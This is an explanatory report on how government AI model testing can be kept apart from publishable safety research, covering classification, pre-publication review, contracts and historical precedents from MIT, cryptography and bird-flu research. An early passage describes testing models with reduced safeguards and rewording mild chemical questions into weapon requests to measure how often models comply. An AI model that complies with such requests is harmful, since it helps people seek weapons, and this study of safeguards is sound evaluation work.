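# Keeping government AI testing apart from publishable AI safety research

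## What is tested, what is kept secret and what can be published

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. The tester sets tasks, runs the model on them, scores the results and draws a conclusion. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills such as mathematics or programming. Governments care most about dangerous skills, namely breaking into computer networks and helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. An evaluation is government-facing if its first audience is a government, whether or not the results are marked secret.

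AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, uses much the same testing but depends on publication. A claim that a model is dangerous, or that a safeguard works, is more credible when other people can see the method and repeat it. Research is publishable if the researchers may release their methods and findings without needing permission on secrecy grounds. When publishable research shares staff, test questions, computers or contracts with secret testing, the restrictions on the secret work can also apply to the open work. Separation means any rule that prevents those restrictions from spreading.

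Two institutes do most of the testing discussed here. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. It is the main federal body that tests models before release, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

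Developers test their own models, but governments have reasons to test them again. A tester may need facts that only cleared people can see to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent or a warhead would work, and most companies employ few such people. Governments also want to test models before the public has them, while a warning can still affect the release.

Government testers also want models with weaker safeguards. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it with them mainly shows how well the refusals work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for measuring both a model's underlying ability before the developer adds safeguards and whether the safeguards hold under attack. They had no access to models without safeguards. To estimate dangerous chemical knowledge in four models from 2024, they used questions mild enough not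 to trigger refusals. They then rewrote those questions as realistic requests for help with a weapon and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o was in the top group for knowledge, at 70 to 75 per cent, and complied with half of the dangerous requests. The knowledge score is only an indirect measure of whether a model can guide someone through a synthesis, which a tester with a reduced-safeguard model can check by asking for one. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have such models under strict security. The Italian site TecnoAndroid reports in *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* that CAISI has sought this kind of access.

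These advantages make the results harder to publish. Tests that use secret weapons knowledge are subject to classification, the developer of an unreleased model has commercial interests to protect, and a model that no longer refuses requests may produce text that should not be published.

### Four reasons for withholding a result

Classification is the most formal reason for secrecy. In the United States, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for it. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that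 disclosure could reasonably be expected to do. A contractor or grantee who believes that a finding needs classification cannot classify it, but must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also forbids them to classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. This second rule should protect much AI safety research from classification, such as studies of why models deceive their users. It offers little protection to tests of weapons knowledge, which clearly relate to national security. If the official cannot set an earlier date, classification normally lasts ten years and can last 25, far longer than any AI model stays current.

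Someone with lawful access to the information can challenge its classification inside the agency, and the order forbids retribution for doing so. They can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, on which the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Advisor each have a member. If the panel rules against an agency, the agency's head can appeal to the President. An outsider can request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to the same panel, though the order exempts information that originated with the sitting President's White House staff.

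Outsiders can also use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue over a refusal. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, the statute's first exemption covers only material that is "in fact properly classified", so a classification marking alone does not justify withholding a record. However, judges tend to defer to agencies on what disclosures would cause damage.

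US agencies now handle sensitive but unclassified information as controlled unclassified information, or CUI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* defines CUI as information that does not qualify as classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. An agency designates the information as CUI. Under the Code's *Challenges to designation of information as CUI*, an authorised holder who thinks the label is wrong should notify the agency that supplied the material. The holder can do so anonymously and can take the matter to dispute resolution if unsatisfied with the response, but must keep applying the controls in the meantime. A researcher who is not an authorised holder cannot use this procedure and has to rely on FOIA.

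Commercial confidentiality begins with the developer. A company that lends an unreleased model to a tester will usually want a contract that protects its launch date, training methods and internal tools, and the contract may give it a say over what the tester publishes. The tester has no ordinary right of appeal, but can bargain before signing or ask for consent afterwards. A court would look at what the parties agreed rather than at what the public would gain. When the information is in government files, another FOIA exemption lets the agency withhold it as confidential business information, and a requester can contest that in court.

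The last reason is that the content itself is hazardous. A working recipe for a toxin, or code that exploits an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, is dangerous whoever owns it and whether or not any official has seen it. The decision to publish often falls to the people who hold the material, who may be the evaluators, their employer or perhaps a journal editor. They share no rules, and there is no body to hear appeals. An author who disagrees with one editor can try another, which makes it harder for a single editor to block publication but also means that the least cautious editor may settle the question. A software flaw becomes much safer to describe once its maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair, but a method for making a pathogen more transmissible remains dangerous.

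Agencies can rely on several of these reasons to withhold a single document. In October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused a FOIA request for records on its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. The office withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which is based on a reading of the government's index by Bot Mutiny, a small site. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal. For 28 of the records, messages that told AI developers which partners could have early access to a model, the government claimed national security, a cybersecurity statute and commercial confidentiality together, so a requester who defeats one claim still faces the other two. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any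 of these claims.

An agency can also decline to publish unclassified material. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson who, asked about the same framework, said of unclassified material "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This may be the most awkward case for research, because an unpublished report that nobody has classified lacks the named author, level, expiry date and chance to contest that come with a classification decision.

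### How secrecy spreads from one project to another

Two features of the US system can extend restrictions from a secret project to an open one, even when the open project contains no secrets.

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the separate facts do not reveal. This is called classification by compilation. Suppose that one document names the software inside a common type of water pump, another gives a model's success rate at attacking that software, and a public register lists the utilities that bought the pump. Together they identify water companies that an attacker with that model could probably break into, even though each source may be harmless alone.

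The rule applies only if all four conditions for classification are met, including the government's ownership or control of the information. A university group with no government tie could assemble the same three documents without falling under the order, though the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately covers nuclear weapons information. Someone who works on both sides is in a worse position. A cleared tester might spend the morning on secret evaluations and the afternoon on an open set of cyber tasks built only from public material. If the choice of tasks mirrors what the secret project found important, that choice may itself be the revealing association. She may not be able to explain to her uncleared co-authors why a harmless-looking task must be removed.

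The other feature is pre-publication review, the duty to submit a text to an agency before release so that the agency can ask for changes or cuts. Everyone must sign a nondisclosure agreement before getting access to classified information, and at the intelligence agencies the duty to submit writings lasts for life. Elsewhere its scope depends on the agency's rules and the agreement the person signed, so a security clearance does not always bring a duty to submit every paper. Where the duty applies, it attaches to the person, so an evaluator who leaves a government post for a university is still bound by it. A paper she writes with her new colleagues may have to wait for agency review even if it draws only on open work.

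American courts have accepted this kind of review. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five writers challenged the review systems of four agencies. The Fourth Circuit upheld the systems as "reasonable" measures to protect sensitive information, and found that they neither violated free speech nor were too vague. According to the court, review covers current and former employees and applies to information that is classified "or otherwise sensitive", so it extends beyond classified material. Under the ruling, authors can still sue over particular cuts.

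There are fewer ways to contest those cuts than to contest the classification of an ordinary document, because Executive Order 13526 excludes texts under pre-publication review from both its challenge procedure and its declassification requests. An author can appeal to the agency and then, if necessary, to a court. One former intelligence official in the case said that almost 80 per cent of the original cuts to his book were dropped when he appealed, Federal News Network reported. His book may not be typical, but it suggests that a first reviewer may cut far more than the agency can defend. A commentator told Federal News Network that reviewers have a strong incentive to cut too much and nothing to discourage them, which is a plausible explanation. A long appeal may do more harm to a paper on this year's AI models than to a book, because the paper may lose most of its value before the appeal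 ends.

### An evaluation taken apart

Different parts of an evaluation are usually kept secret for different reasons. In a hypothetical case, a government institute borrows a reduced-safeguard version of an unreleased model and tests whether it could help criminals attack a water company.

| Part | In the invented case | What may hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who might do what harm, and how) | A gang of middling skill wants to shut down a regional water supply | Classification, if intelligence on a real gang lies behind it; sensitive status, if it describes a real company's defences |
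| Tasks | Forty break-in exercises on a simulated network | Classification, if an exercise copies a secret attack technique |
| Testing method | Ten attempts at each task, with standard hacking tools | Commercial confidentiality, for how the developer weakened the refusals |
| Scores | Success on 26 of the 40 tasks | Commercial confidentiality before launch; classification, if the figure exposes a secret threshold |
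| Transcripts | A full log of the model's commands and reasoning | Content hazard; commercial confidentiality; classification, if the tasks are secret |
| Vulnerabilities found | Two unknown flaws in pump-control software | Content hazard until the maker repairs them; classification, if disclosure would damage national security |
| Conclusion | The model would help the gang substantially, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards before launch | Classification, if the wording gives away secret findings; commercial confidentiality before launch |

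Test scores can be among the hardest parts to release, even though they look the most harmless, because they can reveal classified thresholds. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a classified cyber benchmarking process and a classified threshold above which a model counts as covered, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). If the public learned that a model with 26 successes is covered and a model with 24 is not, it could work out roughly where the threshold lies. Testers also often hold out some tasks, even harmless ones, so that developers cannot train models on the answers and distort the results.

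Much of the testing method can usually be published. The number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rules are of little use to an attacker, but they give other researchers most of what they need to run a similar test on their own tasks. The conclusion is short enough to write in unclassified language, but a summary of classified information must carry that information's markings, so the writer must leave out whatever depends on the secret part. Executive Order 13526 favours this separation. It requires each classified document to show which portions are classified, and it requires classifiers to use a classified addendum, whenever practicable, if only a small part of an otherwise unclassified document needs protection.

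If the institute publishes its conclusion that a model is "substantially helpful" to criminals without the tasks or the scores, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. That may be enough for a minister deciding on a launch, but researchers could not test the claim or build on it.

### Five kinds of separation

Separating people means that researchers who publish never see the secret material. This is the surest protection against pre-publication review, because researchers who haven't signed a secrecy agreement don't have to submit their drafts to an agency. But the open team then lacks the knowledge that makes government testing valuable, and there are too few specialists who understand both AI and weapons for every institute to employ two teams of them.

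Separating data means keeping secret tasks, logs and findings apart from open ones and building the open set from public sources. The same person can then work with both, which helps when staff are scarce but doesn't solve the problem of compilation. Separating places means giving secret work its own rooms, computers and networks. This prevents accidental leaks and makes it easier to show later that an open result came from open material, but it doesn't affect what people remember when they leave the room.

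Secret and open projects get separate contracts. The contract for the open project states in advance who owns the results, what the developer or agency may review, how long the review may take and whether the reviewer may refuse publication. Contracts are the main way to limit commercial confidentiality, because the parties can agree to almost any terms, but they cannot override classification.

Institutional separation places secret and open work in different organisations, for example a security agency and a civilian institute or university. It can bring the other four kinds of separation with it, since separate bodies tend to have their own staff, files, buildings and agreements. How much it protects depends on who has authority over both bodies. Although CAISI is a civilian unit, White House officials told it in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports, according to the Hindustan Times.

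### How to tell whether publication survives

An arrangement counts as preserving the ability to publish if outsiders can see that it does. A promise of openness in a founding document is weak evidence, and so is a single well-made report. Better evidence comes from what is published, how long it is delayed, how complete it is and who can block it.

Ten published reports a year could cover most of an institute's evaluations if it carried out twelve, but only a small share if it carried out a hundred. Outsiders rarely know the total, so an institute is much easier to judge if it publishes the number of evaluations it carried out, including secret ones, even without further details. Some results appear in developers' own documents. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI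 the AI agency we need*. This gives the public some information, but each developer decides what to include.

Lateness is best counted in days from the model's release, because users and other researchers begin to need the result then. A report published after the model has been replaced still helps historians and people who study testing methods, but does little for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. Completeness can be checked against the seven parts of an evaluation. Readers can analyze the result if a report includes the method, the scores, the conclusion and a plain statement that the tasks and transcripts exist but remain private, but not if it includes only the conclusion, even if it comes out promptly.

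The power to stop a report is the hardest to observe, since a successful veto may leave no trace. The written terms help, because they show whether someone may only comment within 30 days or may refuse publication, and whether whoever refuses must give a reason and be named. Interference can also stop short of a veto. When CAISI staff began reporting informally to a White House office in autumn 2026, some critics feared that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted", according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A softened report still counts as published, on time and apparently complete. Outsiders can detect the change only if the evaluators may disclose it or someone else has tested the same model.

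## Before AI, 1945 to 2023: how universities, cryptographers and biologists divided secret from open work

The Second World War left large secret laboratories on some American campuses, and universities had to decide how to separate secret from open research. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed radar with a staff that grew to nearly 4,000. All of its work was secret, as Chan, Friedman and colleagues (2002) recount in *In the Public Interest*, the report of an MIT faculty committee. The FBI investigated staff members, who then signed secrecy agreements. After the war, the staff published what they had learned in 28 volumes, starting in 1947, and engineers used the series as textbooks for at least a generation. Secrecy only delayed publication, because the reason for it ended with the war. The Cold War had no foreseeable end, so universities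 that did secret work needed lasting rules.

### MIT moves its secret work off campus

At MIT, secret and open projects at first shared laboratories. The Research Laboratory of Electronics, which took over the Radiation Laboratory's basic research, began with mostly unclassified projects and gradually took on more classified ones, while graduate students continued to work there. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles, had a "thesis declassification officer" until the late 1960s. It also built the navigation system for the Apollo moon missions. That project drew heavily on military technology but was unclassified because NASA, which paid for it, insisted.

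In 1950 the Air Force asked MIT for help with air defence, and a summer study recommended a new laboratory. MIT's president, James Killian, believed the university should not do classified research on its Cambridge campus, which also had little room for it. MIT therefore built Lincoln Laboratory near an airfield in Bedford, Massachusetts, and moved the Research Laboratory of Electronics' classified projects there. Lincoln is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a non-government organisation runs to do research for a sponsoring agency. In 2026 reformers proposed using such centers to assess AI testing standards.

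Moving the work did not settle whether a university should develop weapons at all. During the Vietnam War, MIT faculty and students organised a research stoppage in March 1969, and protests continued through the year. The executive committee of MIT's governing corporation barred new work on systems intended for operational use as weapons. In May 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that MIT could keep Lincoln under this rule but would have to give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, despite the severe financial cost. MIT renamed it the Draper Laboratory and in 1973 made it an independent non-profit corporation.

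The main objection in the Draper case was to weapons rather than secrecy, which limits its value as a precedent for institutional separation. Divestment also did not end Draper's ties to MIT. In 2002 Draper still supported 50 to 60 MIT graduate students, and MIT received about 85 per cent of the roughly $2 million that Draper gave universities each year. Draper kept its classified projects in small secured areas, and most of its research was unclassified.

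After the attacks of September 2001, MIT asked a faculty committee (Chan and colleagues) whether its rules on secret research still made sense. Any classified or otherwise restricted project on campus needed the provost's approval, and no provost had given it since 1975. The committee recommended banning classified research on campus altogether. It also recommended that no student need a security clearance for a thesis and that MIT store no classified documents on campus. Professors who needed secret material could use Lincoln Laboratory or Draper Laboratory, and MIT would hold their clearances. The committee estimated that as many as 75 professors already had clearances, mostly through other organisations.

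The committee's reasons concerned how secret work affected people who had no part in it. Department heads would need clearances to judge their own staff. Foreign students and visitors could not enter some laboratories. A student working near a classified project might have their thesis classified halfway through. Papers on unclassified research often needed pre-publication review merely because one co-author also did classified research. This last point directly supports the worry that secrecy spreads through people, although the committee did not say how many papers were affected.

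The boundary worked less well for researchers who crossed it. Lincoln's contract required government approval before releasing any information, classified or not. A campus professor who collaborated with Lincoln staff might therefore have to submit papers to the Defense Department even if Lincoln had not paid for the work. The committee considered such review incompatible with open campus research and suggested asking the sponsor for a separate fund, free of the contract's publication terms, for joint projects on campus. It also proposed that students avoid thesis topics in a field close to classified programmes if government review there became more than a prompt check or led to the classification of any part of a thesis.

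Physical distance could not protect MIT from contract terms on its own campus, where federal contracting officers increasingly wanted to review unclassified results for "sensitive" information before publication. MIT refused every time because nobody had defined "sensitive", and the committee urged it to keep refusing. A federal policy, then 17 years old, supported MIT's position.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

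In the late 1970s, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the US government began using export-control law to keep foreigners out of scientific meetings and to block presentations of research it had not previously restricted. The presidents of five research universities protested in 1981. The following year the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. In its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the panel found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that very little of it came through universities. The panel argued that long-term security depended on vigorous research, which openness helps to sustain. It also recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role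 in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

The Defense Department nonetheless proposed clauses in 1984 that would have let its reviewers restrict publication of some findings. The presidents of MIT, Stanford and the California Institute of Technology told the White House they would refuse sensitive but unclassified research on those terms. Richard DeLauer, the department's head of research and engineering, supported the universities.

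President Reagan settled the dispute in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use.

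NSDD-189 makes classification the means of controlling research when national security requires control. An agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards the money, so that a university knows the terms before it accepts. If the research is unclassified, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except as a statute provides. The directive therefore removes the category of research that is nominally open but needs an official's permission to be published. An agency that wants control must use the formal classification system, with its conditions and named official.

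*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), an editorial in Physics Today, called the directive a milestone but cautioned that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". The requests that MIT was refusing in 2002 justified that caution. Chan and colleagues blamed some lower-level research administrators who had read the rules more strictly as the political mood changed. The Department of Defense had to remind the military departments in *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) that the policy still applied. The directive gave universities a strong argument for rejecting a clause, but they still had to notice the clause and be willing to lose the contract.

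It also left large areas uncovered.

- **Private money.** A company that pays for its own research, or for a university's, can restrict publication by contract. NSDD-189 binds federal agencies only in their handling of research that the government funds.
- **Restrictions that a university accepts.** Research that carries limits on publication or on the participation of foreign nationals falls outside the definition, as Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains in its guidance to staff. A university that agrees to one such limit can therefore lose the protection for the whole project, and may then need export licences to share its results with foreign students.
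- **Other statutes.** Congress can impose controls on unclassified work. The USA Patriot Act of 2001, for example, restricted who could handle certain dangerous biological agents.
- **Later classification.** Officials can still classify a result that began as open research. Chan and colleagues knew of such cases, some of which had affected student theses, but described them as extraordinary.

A presidential directive is also easier to replace than a statute, because a later president can revoke it without Congress. This one has lasted, perhaps because agencies that want control can usually get it by using one of the gaps.

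### Cryptographers review their papers voluntarily

Cryptography, the study of codes, had already tried a less strict arrangement. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had little competition from universities. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, scheduled a symposium with several important papers on new encryption methods. An IEEE member wrote to warn that presenting them might violate arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own. The IEEE held the symposium and the government took no action, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the presentations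 would have the universities' legal backing.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson report, describes how the conflict grew. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret from everyone but federal agents or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no justification, end date or route of appeal. It lapsed in June 1978, only after public protests.

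The government had technical reasons for concern. Published methods could help foreign states strengthen their own codes or attack American ones. A single paper could also do damage for decades, because code equipment stays in use so long. Some machines in service dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new ones to last until 2030. But American businesses also needed strong encryption to protect their growing electronic communications from fraud and sabotage, and secrecy could deprive them of it.

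In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. It had nine members, among them mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of every paper on cryptography but rejected it. None of the members had sought a clearance for the task, and they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, and recommended one in 1981 on a trial basis:

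1. The NSA decides which research areas the system covers, after consulting the technical societies.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it a manuscript at the same time as they send it to a journal.
3. It returns the manuscript promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
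5. The author and the journal may publish regardless of the outcome.

Davida cast the group's only vote against the plan and wrote a minority report opposing any restraints. He argued that it would be difficult to distinguish basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would become a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that cryptography needed government control. His first objection has held up well, because a theorem in cryptography can need very little further work to become a usable code.

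By the time Wallerstein wrote, authors had sent the NSA about 46 papers for voluntary review, a substantial number in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. The NSA saw a security problem in two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein did not report how those two papers changed, how long reviews took or how many authors declined to take part, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the system caught the papers that mattered most. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that journals and the agency would review a manuscript at the same time. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article that called for legislation, judged that the voluntary system had failed.

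Wallerstein doubted that other fields could simply copy cryptography's review system. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and few papers caused a problem. The reviewing agency used cryptography every day and understood the papers. An agency that reviews a larger field, or one it knows less well, will probably take longer and ask for more cuts.

Funding raised a similar problem. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, had agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, and suggested that it might fund them instead. The NSF funded Adleman's project itself, but required him to report any result that might need classification and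 to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT, Rivest's employer, rejected this wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and saw no need to be required to wait. MIT and the NSF negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. Both men kept civilian funding only because the NSF had insisted on making its own decision.

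### Biologists try to redact two papers on bird flu

The cryptographers' system assumed that an author could remove a dangerous passage and still publish a useful paper. In 2011, two influenza papers tested this assumption much more severely. The H5N1 strain of bird flu can kill people but does not spread easily between them. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which biologists use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

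The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises on dual use research, which is legitimate biological research that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. Its members deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. They weighed the benefits of sharing the findings against the risk that someone would release a lethal new virus, by accident or on purpose. On 21 November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but not the full data and experimental details, as Discover's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* reported.

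This differed from an ordinary secrecy decision in two ways. The recommendation was not binding, so the journals could have ignored it. The board also accepted that some outsiders needed the missing details. Health officials who knew which mutations made the virus more transmissible could look for them in birds and people. In a statement reproduced by the National Academies, the US government said it was working on a secure way to give them access. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that Science and Nature had agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government set up such a system.

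The channel was never used. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, participants concluded that distributing the full papers only to people who needed them was impractical. Nobody had classified the papers, so there was no list of people cleared to read them. The legitimate readers included laboratory scientists as well as officials in many countries, including those where H5N1 was circulating, and having so many readers made the details harder to keep secret. Someone would have had to hold the full text, decide who qualified and stop each recipient from passing it on, all under rules that many governments would accept. Classification would have supplied the rules but excluded most of the foreign readers the channel was meant to serve.

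The WHO meeting favoured publishing both papers in full. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider manuscripts that the researchers had revised to clarify their results, according to the NIH, the US health research agency that had funded the work. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributed the board's change of position to a better understanding of the benefits for public health. He said his team had been able to explain that viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations to spread between ferrets in this way.

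Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed them by some months but had not kept their main methods secret. A small part of Fouchier's material did stay private. He had given the board additional information that it wanted left out of the paper, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). This was much easier to withhold, since it had never been in the manuscript and the paper did not depend on it.

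Much of the harm came from the timing of the review. The board saw the papers only after the experiments were complete and the manuscripts were with two journals. Deciding what to withhold is easier before the work begins, when a team can still choose a safer experiment or arrange who will receive the details. NSDD-189 takes this approach by telling agencies to consider classification before they make an award, but it offers little help when a result's danger becomes clear only at the end.

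### The Heilbronn Institute divides the working week

The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, instead has some researchers do both secret and open work. In 2005 it established the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research with the University of Bristol. The institute's research fellows spend half their time on classified problems for GCHQ and half on mathematics of their own choice. About 50 fellows at several universities work under this arrangement. The institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships in Pure Mathematics, Data Science, and Quantum Computing* (2025) sets out the terms.

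| | Internal research | External research |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problems | The head of the institute, with GCHQ | The fellow |
| Who is responsible for the programme | The head of the institute | The chair, a university professor |
| Where it happens | Secure premises near the host university | The university or anywhere else |
| Who owns the results | The institute | The university or fellow, under the university's usual rules; GCHQ gets a free licence to exploitable inventions |
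| Publication | No discussion elsewhere, even in general terms, without GCHQ's explicit permission | In the usual way |

The two halves of the arrangement are in different places and have different managers and ownership rules, and only the mathematicians move between them. These fellows must be British nationals living in the UK, though they may hold a second nationality. They must obtain and keep Developed Vetting, a demanding security clearance, or the university and the institute can end the fellowship. They are subject to the Official Secrets Act and cannot travel freely to certain countries. In return they receive a three-year university post with no compulsory teaching, a supplement of £3,500 a year and a place among colleagues who publish.

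Fellows at the Heilbronn Institute do seem to keep publishing. The institute's *Research* page links to what it describes as a complete list of their papers since 2014, and reports that many have appeared in highly ranked journals. The institute uses the quality of those papers as a measure of its own performance, which gives its managers a reason to protect the open work. The list cannot show how many fellows delayed a paper, dropped a topic or chose an external subject far from their internal one to avoid trouble.

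The written terms do not require fellows to submit external papers to GCHQ, but they also do not specify what happens if a fellow's own theorem turns out to bear on a secret problem. Varsity's *Concern over GCHQ interference* reports an allegation by a critic of GCHQ's wider programme of university security research that the agency gives academics a harmless secret so that it can demand to review their publications for life. A GCHQ spokesman responded by stressing the importance of universities to national security and prosperity. The allegation is weak evidence about the Heilbronn Institute's mathematicians, because it comes from one critic and concerns security research rather than the Institute. It does identify where such a scheme could fail, since fellows still remember their secret work during the half of the week they spend on open research.

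Secrecy about the internal half has also failed at least once. The Bristol Cable (2017) reported on a leaked document from the institute, the "Data Mining Research Problem Book". The mathematician Tom Leinster, who contributed comments to the newspaper's investigation, calls the institute GCHQ's "mathematical brand" in *The Heilbronn Institute and the University of Bristol* (2017). He sees its fellowships as a way to recruit academics despite their suspicion of mass surveillance. Publishing every external paper on time would not resolve this objection, because colleagues could still doubt the independence of the people who publish.

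### When a company owns the thing under test

No company in these cases could take away what the researchers were studying. MIT's engineers, the cryptographers and the flu researchers all had their own designs, proofs or viruses, but an AI evaluator usually has to borrow the model on the developer's terms. NSDD-189 offers little protection because it covers neither testing that a company pays for nor confidentiality clauses that limit publication.

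MIT's rules for industrial sponsors are a closer model. According to Chan and colleagues, a company may check a paper for patentable inventions and its confidential information, but has no right to approve the content or alter the results. The checks and any patent filing must be finished within 90 days, which MIT may extend by 30. An AI developer and an evaluator could similarly agree that the developer may protect its information but not control the evaluator's conclusions. The deadline would need to be shorter, because AI results date quickly. MIT also limits the confidential information its researchers receive and turns down any project in which a student would have to handle it. An evaluator of an unreleased model cannot be so strict, because the model itself is confidential.

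Publishing safely may be easier in AI than it was in the flu dispute. Health officials needed the details that made the flu papers dangerous, but most readers of an AI evaluation do not need the dangerous transcripts. Researchers who want to repeat the test do need its tasks, so someone still has to decide who may have them, though for a smaller group. Dividing one person's time between secret and open work looks harder in AI than in mathematics. A Heilbronn fellow can choose a problem for their public research that is unrelated to codes, whereas someone who tests models for a government and also does open AI safety research will often be working on the same models and weaknesses in both roles.

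Researchers were most able to publish where someone outside the government could refuse a restriction. MIT could reject a contract clause, a cryptographer could ignore the NSA's advice, and a journal could print a paper against the biosecurity board's wishes. Staff at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had no comparable freedom and needed approval to publish even unclassified work. An AI evaluator can also refuse a developer's terms, but may then have no model to test.

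## The United States from 2023 to May 2026: a civilian institute beside classified testing

The US government put its first institute for testing advanced AI models inside a civilian agency that develops standards. The institute, now called CAISI, grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, although the order did not mention it directly. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced the institute in early November, and the Commerce Department established it in February 2024. In the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, who joined the institute early as a policy adviser, listed its tasks as writing guidelines, doing research and testing models before release.

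The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has worked on measurement and standards for more than 120 years. Standards are of little use unless other people can read them, so NIST was well suited to publishable research. But the institute's first subjects were cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the use of AI to develop more AI. Agencies that work in secret hold much of the government's knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, so the institute needed their help from the start.

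The institute also needed the developers' help, because it was not a regulator and could not order a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the company on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

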